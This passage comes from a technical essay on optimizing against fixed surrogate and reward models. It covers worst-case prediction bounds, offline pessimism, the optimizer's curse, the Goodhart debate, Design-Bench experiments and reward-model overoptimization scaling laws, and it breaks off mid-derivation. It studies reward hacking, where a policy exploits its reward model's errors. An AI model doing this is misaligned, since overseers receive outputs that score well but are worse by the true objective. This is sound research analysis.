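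The bound can't be improved, because two functions reach it in opposite directions. Let $k_n(z,x) = k(z,x) - k_z^\top K^{-1}k_x$, the covariance between $z$ and $x$ that remains after the readings. It is zero whenever $z$ is a measured location, and it equals $\sigma^2(x)$ at $z = x$. Now define

$$f_\pm(z) = \mu(z) \pm \frac{\sqrt{M^2-\|\mu\|^2}}{\sigma(x)}\,k_n(z,x).$$

Both functions pass through every reading. The added part is orthogonal to $\mu$ and has norm $\sqrt{M^2-\|\mu\|^2}$, so both have norm exactly $M$. At $x$, one lies above the prediction and the other below it, each by the largest possible error.

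With the three sensors from the first example, an exact reading of 1.1 at A and $M = 2$, the prediction at C is 0.22, the standard deviation is 0.98 and the square root is 1.67. One function puts C at 1.86, the hottest of the three locations, and the other puts it at −1.42, the coldest. Since the data are the same, any deterministic rule makes the same choice in both cases. If the engineer picks C and it is cold, she loses 2.52. If she picks A and C is hot, she loses 0.76. Tossing a suitably weighted coin cuts the expected loss in the worse case to 0.58. No rule can reduce it to zero from these data, but one reading at C would show which function is the true one.

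More computation doesn't help, because any program that predicts $f(x)$ from the data gives the same answer for both functions. Their values at $x$ are $2\sigma(x)\sqrt{M^2-\|\mu\|^2}$ apart, so the error is at least $\sigma(x)\sqrt{M^2-\|\mu\|^2}$ for one of them. The prediction $\mu(x)$ lies halfway between the two values and has the smallest possible worst-case error. *Fast approximation by periodic kernel-based lattice-point interpolation with application in uncertainty quantification* (2020) contains a more general proof for all algorithms, linear or not, that use the same function values.

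A larger model can still predict better if it fits the data better than a poorly fitted old one, or if it adds knowledge from elsewhere, as a pretrained language model does. In the formula, such knowledge corresponds to a better kernel or a smaller $M$. It might well be the most valuable thing a reward model has, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

More data of the same kind may not help much either. Maddalena and colleagues prove that an extra exact value never widens the range of possible values at any location. However, it may barely narrow the range at the locations of interest. For noisy data, Lahr and colleagues derive the exact worst-case range when the total squared noise has a known limit but the errors may be biased or correlated. In their simulations with up to 1,000 data points, this range eventually stopped narrowing noticeably. A standard bound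 that assumes independent errors averaging to zero kept narrowing, which is misleading if that assumption is false.

### Functions that are easy to learn but hard to optimize from samples

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) prove in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that a surrogate can predict nearly all options well and still not be good enough to optimize. Their result holds for an ordinary and widely used class of functions, so it addresses the objection that the worst cases above are contrived.

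Suppose an advertiser can rent $k$ of $n$ billboards. Each person has a weight, and the value of a set of billboards is the total weight of the people who pass at least one of them. Functions of this form are called coverage functions, where "coverage" refers to the people reached, not to how well a dataset covers the options. A sample is a set of billboards drawn from some distribution, together with its value. In the table, $\epsilon$ is any small positive constant, and the numbers of samples and queries are polynomial in $n$.

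| Task | What is possible |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the value of new sets from the same distribution | Within a factor of $1-\epsilon$ on nearly all of them |
| Find the best $k$ billboards with value queries | At least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the maximum |
| Find the best $k$ billboards from samples alone | No guarantee of a fraction $n^{-1/5+\epsilon}$ of the maximum |

With 100,000 billboards, $n^{-1/5}$ is 10%, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem concerns large $n$, so the 10% only gives a sense of scale. The bound holds for every sampling distribution, even for algorithms with unlimited computing time. If the number of people is only polynomial in $n$, the proven bound is weaker, $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$, but still goes to zero.

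In their proof, Balkanski and colleagues hide one good group of billboards among many bad ones. They put a small share of the billboards into about $n^{1/5}$ groups of $k$, with $k$ close to $n^{2/5}$, and use the rest as a mask. The billboards in the good group mostly reach different people, while those in a bad group overlap heavily, so a whole bad group is worth roughly $n^{1/5}$ times less than the whole good group.

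A small random set contains only a few billboards from any one group, and the construction makes a few good billboards worth exactly as much as a few bad ones. A large random set contains so many masking billboards that they reach everyone. Either way, the sample's value is almost certainly the same whichever group is good. The algorithm may learn how the billboards divide into groups, but it can only guess which group to rent. If it could make queries, it could find the good group by evaluating each group once.

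A surrogate that treats every group as bad would predict almost every sample correctly. It would be far off on the set the advertiser wants, which the sampling distribution almost never produces. This resembles the rare bad answers in the first section, except that here the surrogate underestimates a good set, so the optimizer misses it.

The result doesn't cover every kind of function. If the value of a set is the sum of its members' values, an algorithm can estimate each member's value by comparing the average value of samples with and without it. This recovers nearly the best set, provided the sampling includes members independently and often enough. The guarantee gets weaker as the members interact more. If other members can reduce a member's contribution by at most half, the best possible guarantee in this sampling model is 40% of the maximum, according to a later result that Balkanski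 and colleagues cite.

A simple shape, such as convexity, does not always make a function easy to minimize from fixed data. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and an optimizer that can query the function can minimize it efficiently. But Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* that getting anywhere near the minimum from samples can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension, even for convex functions that are easy to learn.

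### Why optimism stops being useful

GP-UCB ranks uncertain options higher because querying them will resolve the uncertainty. Offline methods cannot make queries, so they often avoid uncertain regions, as Kim and colleagues observe. The usual offline rule, pessimism, ranks options by the lower end of the confidence band. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) introduces online learning with a rule that picks the option with the highest upper limit, and offline learning with one that picks the option with the highest lower limit.

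In the earlier example with three options, the surrogate gives A, B and C means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 0.1 and 1. Their true values are 0, 1 and 2. With a band of two standard deviations, the lower ends are 0, 0.8 and −2, so the pessimistic choice is B.

| Rule | Choice from fixed data | Regret | Long-run choice with true readings | Regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
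| Optimism (highest upper end) | A | 2 | C | 0 |
| Greedy (highest mean) | A | 2 | B | 1 |
| Pessimism (highest lower end) | B | 1 | B | 1 |

Optimism picks the worst option when the data are fixed, and no new reading can correct the mistake. It is the only one of the three rules that finds C when readings are allowed. Pessimism does equally well in both settings, because it chooses B from the start and its readings there do not make it switch.

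A short argument shows what pessimism guarantees. Let $b(x)$ be the half-width of the band at $x$ and $L(x)$ its lower end, and suppose the band contains $f$. If pessimism picks $\hat x$, then for any other option $x$,

$$f(\hat x) \;\ge\; L(\hat x) \;\ge\; L(x) \;\ge\; f(x) - 2b(x).$$

The regret is therefore at most

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \big(f(x^*) - f(x)\big) + 2b(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

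Setting $x = x^*$ shows that the regret is at most twice the half-width at the best option. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, think this bound was already folklore. In the example, the best option, C, gives a bound of 4. Option B gives a tighter bound of $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, and the actual regret is 1.

The argument nearly mirrors the one for GP-UCB, whose regret in a round is at most twice the half-width at the option it chooses. That bound is the better one when new readings arrive, because each reading narrows the band at the chosen option. Without new readings, the bound is poor because an optimistic rule picks options partly for their wide bands. The bound for a pessimistic rule depends on options that the optimizer's choice can't influence, and it is small if the data happen to include enough scores of a good option.

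*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) separates these two kinds of loss. One comes from what it calls spurious correlation. The greedy choice depends on the same data as the surrogate's errors, so it tends to be an option that the data make look better than it is. Pessimism removes this loss if its band is valid. The other comes from intrinsic uncertainty about the best option, which no rule can remove.

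### The guarantee depends on coverage

Coverage is how well the existing data represent the points an optimizer may choose. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with a number $C^*$. For a choice among separate options, $C^*$ is 1 divided by the best option's share of the data. With $N$ scores in total and values between 0 and 1, pessimism's expected regret is at most of order

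$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}},$$

ignoring logarithms. This is the same as one over the square root of the number of scores the best option is expected to have. If the best option accounts for a tenth of 10,000 scores, the expression is 0.03. If it accounts for one score in 10,000, the expression is 1, which is the whole range of values and guarantees nothing. For $C^* \ge 2$, no other rule can achieve a better rate.

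This requirement is weaker than the usual alternative, which is that the data cover every option, including the bad ones. Pessimism works without measurements of bad options because their wide confidence bands keep their lower bounds low.

For policies, $C^*$ compares how often the best policy makes a choice with how often that choice appears in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their analysis also allows another policy in place of the best one, so pessimism can also be guaranteed to do nearly as well as a good policy that is represented in the data. For a language model, such a policy might write answers like the best ones annotators have already compared. If much better answers exist but look unlike anything in the data, the guarantee does not extend to finding them.

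### Is pessimism the only sensible rule?

By a common standard, it isn't even better than optimism. Xiao and colleagues consider $k$ separate options, where option $i$ has $n_i$ noisy scores with mean $\hat\mu_i$, and rules that pick the option with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero makes it greedy. They prove that every $\alpha$ within the usual width of the confidence band gives a worst-case expected regret of at most

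$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}},$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that depends on $k$ and the counts. They also prove that no rule can do better than this by more than a logarithmic factor. All three attitudes are therefore nearly minimax optimal, meaning that their worst cases are nearly as good as possible.

The worst case depends on the option with the fewest scores. That option might be the best or the worst, and we can't determine which from the data. Pessimism fails if it is the best, and optimism fails if it is the worst. If A's true value in our example had been 3, optimism would have correctly picked it and pessimism would have lost 2. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every individual problem, although such rules exist for online choice.

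This undercuts the claim that pessimism is the optimal offline rule. But minimax optimality guarantees little when some options have hardly any scores. If even one option has only a single score, the bound above exceeds the full range of values, so it guarantees nothing useful for any of the three rules. Most of a language model's possible answers have no scores at all.

Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism still guarantees a regret proportional to the difficulty of predicting the best option's value, up to a slowly growing logarithmic factor. For the optimistic and greedy rules, the ratio of regret to this difficulty grows faster on some problems. When the data are informative about the best option, pessimism benefits from that information, while the other two rules can still choose a bad option that has few scores.

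Pessimism's condition for success is also likely to hold more often than optimism's. Pessimism does well if at least one good option is well measured. Optimism needs every option worse than some good option to be well measured. Xiao and colleagues compare the regret bounds when a random subset of the options has unlimited scores and each of the rest has one. With two options, pessimism provably has the better bound at least half the time. With ten options, five of them well measured, it has the better bound at least 99.6% of the time. These figures compare upper bounds, but pessimism also had lower actual regret than the other two rules in simulations, on a share of problems that approached 100% as the number of options grew.

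By this reasoning, the case for pessimism looks strong for language models, because nobody could rule out all the bad answers one by one. But pessimism requires a valid confidence band, and a basic reward model doesn't provide one.

### What must the surrogate get right?

A surrogate that is accurate everywhere is good enough for optimization. Balkanski and colleagues show that if an algorithm can learn a coverage function to within a factor of $1 \pm 1/n^2$ on every set, greedy selection on the learned function reaches about 63% of the maximum. But that is far more accuracy than anyone can expect from data, and some functions can be optimized from samples without it. Researchers looked for a weaker condition in two papers from 2026.

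*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surrogate has to rank designs correctly and that the accuracy of its values matters less. Adding 10 to every prediction would ruin the accuracy without changing the ranking. The paper defines the ranking error as the probability that the surrogate scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one. If the true values of the two groups differ by at least $\gamma$, this error is at most $4/\gamma^2$ times the sum of the mean squared errors in the two groups. Accurate values therefore imply a good ranking, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ the factor is 400, so the guarantee requires very accurate values.

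The bound for a surrogate trained directly on rankings has a mismatch term that grows with the distance between the training data and the near-optimal designs, so the guarantee again depends on how well the data cover those designs. The theoretical case that ranking beats regression is less convincing, because the bound given for regression has no mismatch term, and comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which method does better.

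A low ranking error also doesn't guarantee successful optimization. Suppose there are a million bad designs and the surrogate scores just one of them above all the good ones. The ranking error is one in a million, yet an optimizer that finds the surrogate's maximum will choose that design. Developers of reward models already use a ranking objective when they train on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and it doesn't solve this problem.

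In practice, optimization from fixed data can work well. On five standard design tasks, all seven methods that Lyu and colleagues compare found designs better than any in the data. For DNA sequences of length 8 designed to bind to a protein, their own method reached 0.988 on a scale where 1 is the best known sequence, while the best in the data scored 0.439. However, the benchmark let each method propose 128 designs, evaluated them all with the true objective, and reported the best. That amounts to one round of queries at the end, which isn't available to someone who has to commit to a single untested design.

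Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, require only that every surrogate value the optimizer looks up during its run be within a factor of $1\pm\beta$ of the true one. Errors elsewhere don't affect the result, because the optimizer never uses those values. If the optimizer greedily selects $k$ items and the objective belongs to a class that includes coverage functions, this condition guarantees a result of at least a fixed fraction of the maximum, where the fraction depends on $\beta$ and $k$.

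| Items selected | Guaranteed fraction, no errors | Guaranteed fraction, errors up to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |

So small errors add up over a long search. Qian and colleagues prove similar results for a local search that adds and removes items, and for gradient descent on convex functions, where the surrogate's gradients must be accurate along the path.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the optimizer searches more thoroughly. A short search visits few points, which may all be close to the data, but a search for the surrogate's global maximum requires the surrogate to be accurate almost everywhere. The surrogate's errors also affect which points the optimizer visits, so nobody can check the condition from the old data alone. Checking it requires true scores at those points, which Bayesian optimization collects as it runs.

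## Can correct uncertainty make up for missing queries?

The worst-case errors in the previous section require an unlucky true objective. An agent with correct beliefs about how its surrogate goes wrong would already have allowed for bad luck. Answers that such an agent expects to be worth 2 are worth 2 on average, no matter how many answers it searched through or whether anyone checks. This is the strongest objection to premise 5, and its mathematics is correct.

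### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a surrogate gives every option $x$ a score $\hat f(x)$, and the error in each score averages to zero. The agent picks the option $\hat x$ with the highest score. Its disappointment is $\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)$, the score minus the true value. You might expect this to average to zero as well, but it doesn't. If $x^*$ is the best option, then

$$\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(x^*) - f(x^*).$$

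The left inequality holds because $\hat x$ has the highest score, and the right one because $x^*$ has the highest true value. The error at $x^*$ averages to zero, so the average disappointment is at least zero. It is positive if the agent sometimes picks an option worse than the best.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

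Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. The curse comes from errors that differ between options. An error that all options share leaves the ranking unchanged, and it causes no disappointment on average if it is as likely to be low as high.

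*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the agent is too optimistic about the results of its decisions, but the decisions themselves aren't necessarily bad.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to treat the scores as noisy evidence. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values, and a second distribution for how the scores scatter around them. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior mean $\mu(x)$ for each option, and the agent picks the option with the highest posterior mean. Its average disappointment is then zero:

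$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\hat x) - f(\hat x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mu(\hat x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat x)\mid \text{scores}\big]\Big] = 0.$$

This works because the agent's choice depends only on the scores. Once we fix the scores, $\hat x$ is fixed too, and $\mu(\hat x)$ is by definition the average true value given those scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a similar argument that the agent's choices are at least as good, on average, as those of an agent that follows the raw scores.

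For example, suppose 1,000 options are scored by their true values plus errors, all independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and the highest one averages about 4.6. True values account for half the variance in the scores, so the posterior mean is half the score. The agent therefore expects about 2.3 from the highest-scoring option, and that option's true value does average about 2.3.

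A Gaussian process makes this correction automatically. With a noise variance of 1, the formula for $\mu_1$ in the first section gives a prediction of half the reading at the measured location.

Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so in this example the agent picks the same option but expects less from it. The correction changes the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. An agent that trusts the labels picks the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

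The proof also assumes that the agent's prior matches the way the true values arise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* calls this step a "subtle sleight-of-hand". Suppose the agent in the example with 1,000 options thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 3 when it is really 1. It then takes only a tenth off each score and expects about 4.1 from the option it picks, which is worth 2.3 on average. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating part of the prior from the scores, which helps if the options are similar enough that the score of one is evidence about the others.

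Here the agent picks the same option despite the wrong prior, so the only harm is disappointment. A mistake about which scores are noisy can do much more harm.

### When the error model is wrong

Now suppose there are 10,000 options. For 9,900 of them everything is as before, but the other 100 have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The agent doesn't know this and keeps halving every score.

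| | Score | Value the agent expects | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring option, one of the noisy 100 | 25 | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| Highest-scoring ordinary option | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The highest score almost always belongs to one of the noisy options. Those scores should be divided by 101, because true value accounts for only 1/101 of their variance. The agent therefore picks an option barely better than a random one and passes over an ordinary option worth about 2.7. More search makes this worse, because the winner's predicted value grows much faster than its true value.

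The agent would not need to know which options are noisy, only that one in a hundred has the larger error. It would then recognize a score of 25 as far too high for an ordinary option and discount it almost entirely. It would instead choose an option with a score of around 4.3 and expect a true value of about 1.9, which would be correct on average. The *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, describes the same pattern in simulations. When the size of the error varied randomly between options, the expected true value rose with the score at first but fell back toward the average at very high scores.

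This counts in favour of the Bayesian remedy, since a rough allowance for scores that are much noisier than usual recovers most of the loss. But the agent has to make that allowance in advance, and ordinary testing may not show that it is needed. If a developer checked the error model on 50 randomly chosen options, there would be a 60% chance that the sample included none of the noisy ones.

### The dispute over the prior

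Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposes giving an AI our best guess at the true objective together with our uncertainty about that guess. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. If its designers add only a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it steers around the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong would instead tell the robot that people value about one in six of the objects in its way, each a tenth as much as the baby. The robot then takes some care with unlabelled objects, and its best route takes nine turns and runs over two of them, for an expected loss of $9 + 2\times\frac{10}{6} \approx 12.3$ points.

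Armstrong knows that people are overconfident about such estimates. In a second version, people actually value one object in three. They first tell the robot they value one in twelve, raise this to one in nine after it crushes too much, and stop at one in six. The robot infers that their guesses are always too low and raises its own estimate to one in three. Armstrong concludes that if we account for all our uncertainty properly, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all."

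Armstrong's later post *All I know is Goodhart* shows that uncertainty alone is not enough. Suppose that, for every course of action, the agent thinks the surrogate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount. These possibilities cancel in the expected value, so the agent maximizes the surrogate exactly as if it were certain. In the example with 1,000 options, the agent's beliefs are not symmetric around the score, because its prior implies that a score of 4.6 is probably too high.

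Armstrong proposes telling the agent that maximizing the surrogate does worse than some default policy. This breaks the symmetry, so the agent no longer maximizes the surrogate blindly. A commenter replies that ruling out one policy doesn't achieve much, since the agent can look for another that exploits the surrogate differently.

Abram Demski answered Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrawing his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the optimizer's-curse form of Goodhart's law. His main argument is that the proof treats the prior as objectively correct. A real agent can at best hope that one of the hypotheses it considers is true, and for something as complicated as human preferences, this may well be false. Such an agent can update on many observations by Bayes' rule and still overestimate predictably.

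Demski therefore asks for calibration, meaning that across all the occasions when the agent predicts a value of 2, the true values should average 2. A learner can achieve this by comparing its predictions with outcomes, provided it has plenty of outcomes to compare. But a strong optimizer looks for extreme predictions, and the agent has seen few or no outcomes for those.

Demski also doubts that giving the true objective a reasonable share of the probability is enough. Suppose an agent gives it 40% and mistaken alternatives the other 60%, with every objective scored from 0 to 1. An option worth 0.59 on every objective loses to one worth 0 on the true objective and 1 on all the others, because the second option has an expected value of 0.6. Demski thinks the plausible objectives would usually overlap, since they all fit the same evidence, so the realistic case should be better than this, but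 he knows of no guarantee that it would be.

The AI Safety Camp team accepts that maximizing expected value is the best an agent can do with ideal beliefs. It also accepts that an agent with estimated beliefs maximizes only an approximation to the right expected value. This approximation is another surrogate, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. The agent could add beliefs about the errors in its beliefs, but these would also need estimating, and the team doubts that further levels help. It also observes that the best actions usually lie outside the region where the designers have much data, so an agent that looks for them relies heavily on its prior.

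In another forum discussion, a reply calls this form of Goodhart's law a problem that professional statisticians solved decades ago, citing Smith and Winkler and a 1961 paper by James and Stein on shrinking estimates. As a rule of thumb, the reply suggests subtracting about five standard deviations from each predicted value. In the example with 10,000 options, this wouldn't help an agent with the wrong error model. The agent believes every option has the same standard deviation, about 0.7, so it would subtract about 3.5 from every prediction and still choose the same noisy option. Uncertainty estimates that differ between options, such as those from an ensemble of models, might do better, and a later section discusses them.

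The participants in this exchange disagree about whether anyone can trust the prior at the points that optimization selects, not about the theorem. Ben-Haim asks "where do you get these pdf's?" about the probability distributions that the remedy requires.

For some problems, earlier experiments can supply a good prior. A company that has run hundreds of similar experiments has seen how large the true effects tend to be and how noisy its measurements are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) concludes that a well-motivated prior is often sufficient in applied work, and therefore calls checking its calibration vital. This conclusion is reasonable in such cases because the next experiment resembles the earlier ones.

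A policy trained on a fixed reward model is a harder case. Past comparisons show how large the reward model's errors are on the old answers. A developer can apply those error sizes to the trained policy's answers only by assuming that nothing that affects the errors has changed.

Defenders of the Bayesian remedy also often bring in new information. Armstrong's robot learns that people guess too low by watching how they react to what it crushed. Another participant in the debate with Demski would have the agent ask its overseer whenever plausible objectives disagree about a plan. The forum reply recommends small, safe experiments on unfamiliar plans that look promising. These suggestions are sensible, but each involves something like a query, so they don't show that correct uncertainty is enough without one.

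In the comments on Armstrong's proposal, Wei Dai raised the hardest case. He asked how the AI would discover the mistake if people entered the value of some kind of computation as 0, with complete certainty, when that computation is in fact terrible. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was still aspirational and underdeveloped. He had already acknowledged in the post that some human uncertainty may not fit any model the AI has.

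### The two jobs of a query

Even if the agent's beliefs are correct, a query can reduce its uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 options, the chosen option is worth about 2.3 on average, but the best of the thousand is worth about 3.2. The average regret is therefore 0.9, although the average disappointment is zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments in randomized experiments, explains that the two differ because regret depends only on which option the agent picks, not on the value it predicts for that option. Correct beliefs make the prediction right on average, but the agent needs more information to make a better choice. If it could measure the ten highest-scoring options exactly and take the best, it would get about 3.0.

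An agent with correct beliefs can still be very uncertain. If the scores contained almost no information, the agent would expect an average result from its choice and get one, so it would not be disappointed. But its regret would be about as large as if it had chosen at random.

A query can also reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose someone measures the winner among the 10,000 options, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The agent predicts 12.6, but the reading averages 0.25. Under the agent's model, the prediction is off by ten standard deviations, so a single query is enough to show that the model is badly wrong.

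An agent that only updates within its existing model won't draw that conclusion. It attributes most of the difference to chance and lowers its estimate to about 8.5. It would take about nine readings to bring this option below the 2.7 of the best ordinary one. The agent would then turn to the next noisy option, and it might need on the order of a hundred readings to get through them all. An engineer who compares the first reading with the prediction can reject the error model from that reading alone.

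A fresh measurement of the chosen option doesn't require a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if an agent picks an option using one set of scores and then evaluates it with a second, independent set, the second score is right on average. Machine-learning researchers hold back test data for the same reason. But the second score's errors must be independent of the first's and average to zero, and rescoring the option with the same reward model meets neither condition.

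The regret bound for GP-UCB assumes that the kernel and the noise level are right, so it covers only how queries reduce uncertainty that is already correct. Queries can also reveal that the model is wrong, which is a practical benefit the theorem doesn't cover. An agent that uses its own beliefs to decide when a query is worthwhile can easily miss this benefit. In the example with 10,000 options, the agent believes the noisy winner is about ten standard deviations better than any ordinary option, so it sees almost no point in querying to compare them. GP-UCB, by contrast, queries every option it chooses, including those its model is sure about.

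## What happened in experiments that optimized a fixed model?

An engineer who designs proteins, materials or robots may have thousands of old test results and no way to run new tests. She can fit a network to the old results and search for the design with the highest predicted score. This is Bayesian optimization without queries to the true objective. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, turned eight such problems into a benchmark. Each method gets a fixed dataset and proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark computes their true scores only after that. Kim and colleagues call reward hacking in such problems "objective hacking".

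### Gradient ascent on a learned model

The simplest method in the benchmark trains an ordinary neural network on the old designs. It then changes each of the 128 best designs in 200 small steps, always in the direction that raises the network's prediction fastest. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the true scores of the resulting designs on seven tasks. The scales differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

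| Task | Best old design | Best of 128 new designs | Median new design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA that binds a certain protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.838 |
| DNA with high ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 |
| Shape of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
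| Shape of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |

The Ant robot is the clearest failure. A design consists of 60 numbers for the size, position and orientation of the robot's limbs, and the true score depends on how fast the robot runs in a simulator. The best existing design, which was among the starting points, scored 0.565. After 200 steps toward higher scores predicted by the network, the best of the 128 robots scored 0.293, so the engineer would have done better to build the best existing design.

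For the hopping robot, the result depends heavily on the final round of queries, which picks the best of the 128 new controllers. The best new controller roughly matches the best old one on average, with large variation between trials, but the median new controller scores only 0.092. An engineer who picked one of the 128 without testing it would probably get a bad one.

On five of the seven tasks, though, plain gradient ascent found a design better than any in the data. This result is easiest to explain for the binding task, where each design is a sequence of eight letters from an alphabet of four. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, and the dataset contains about half of them. The best sequences are missing from the data, but the network was trained on similar ones.

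A network can also find a design better than any in its data by combining parts of different designs. Trabucco and colleagues illustrate this in *Design-Bench* with the function $f(x,y) = -x^2-y^2$. If some old designs have a good $x$ and others a good $y$, a network that learns the two effects separately can find a design with both. As with choosing a set of items from samples, this gets harder the more the parts interact. For the D'Kitty robot, slightly changing only one leg's orientation can sharply reduce the true score.

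The success with superconductors is less certain than the failure with the Ant robot because nobody synthesized the proposed materials. Their "true" scores are predictions from a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fitted to laboratory measurements. The forest ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but a material that both the network and the forest overestimate would still count as a success. The Ant robot's scores come from a simulator, not a model fitted to data, so they don't have this problem.

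In their paper on conservative models, Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true score at each step. Plain gradient ascent did well when the number of steps was tuned by hand, but the true score soon got worse with further steps. An engineer with only the old data can't tune the number of steps this way.

### Bayesian optimization that queries its own surrogate

*Design-Bench* also includes a version of Bayesian optimization that doesn't query the true objective while optimizing. It fits a Gaussian process and proposes new designs as usual, but a network trained on the existing data scores them, so the regret bound doesn't apply.

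In the earlier example with two options, feeding predictions back as readings left the optimizer stuck on the worse option. The benchmark results were much better. On six of the eight tasks, the best of the 128 proposals scored at least slightly higher than the best old design. For the Ant robot, the best proposal scored 0.819, far above the score from plain gradient ascent.

One possible reason is that many proposals stayed close to the best design in the data, where the network was accurate. The median proposal scored almost the same as that design on three tasks: 0.567 against 0.565 for the Ant robot, 0.883 against 0.884 for D'Kitty, and 0.439 for both on the binding task. The method did fail on the fluorescent protein, where its best proposal averaged 0.254 and the best design in the data scored 0.789.

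Drug designers face the same problem when a program generates molecules to suit a learned scoring function. A review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, warns that the generator may exploit spurious correlations in the scoring function without learning what makes a molecule work. The results were more encouraging in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, where researchers fitted a model to chemists' preferences, kept it fixed, and generated 500 molecules that it rated favorable and 500 that it rated unfavorable. The favorable ones had a reasonable mix of features typical of drugs, while the unfavorable ones had long flexible chains and reactive groups. The researchers looked at only some of the molecules, so although this shows that the fixed model captured much of the chemists' taste, it doesn't show that further optimization against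 the model would be safe.

### A synthetic true objective for language models

Measuring overoptimization in language models takes many human judgments, because it requires an accurate score on the true objective at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and defined its score as the true objective.

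The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy using only the score from one of the smaller models, and recorded the gold model's score alongside it.

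They compared two kinds of optimization. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It involves no training, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.6 for $n=100$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy step by step, and can move it much further.

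In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and let $R(d)$ be the average gold score after subtracting that of the starting policy. These formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

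Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very short runs. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, but it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

### Where the true score peaks

The peak is where the derivative of $R$ is zero. For best-of-$n$, this gives

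$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, it gives

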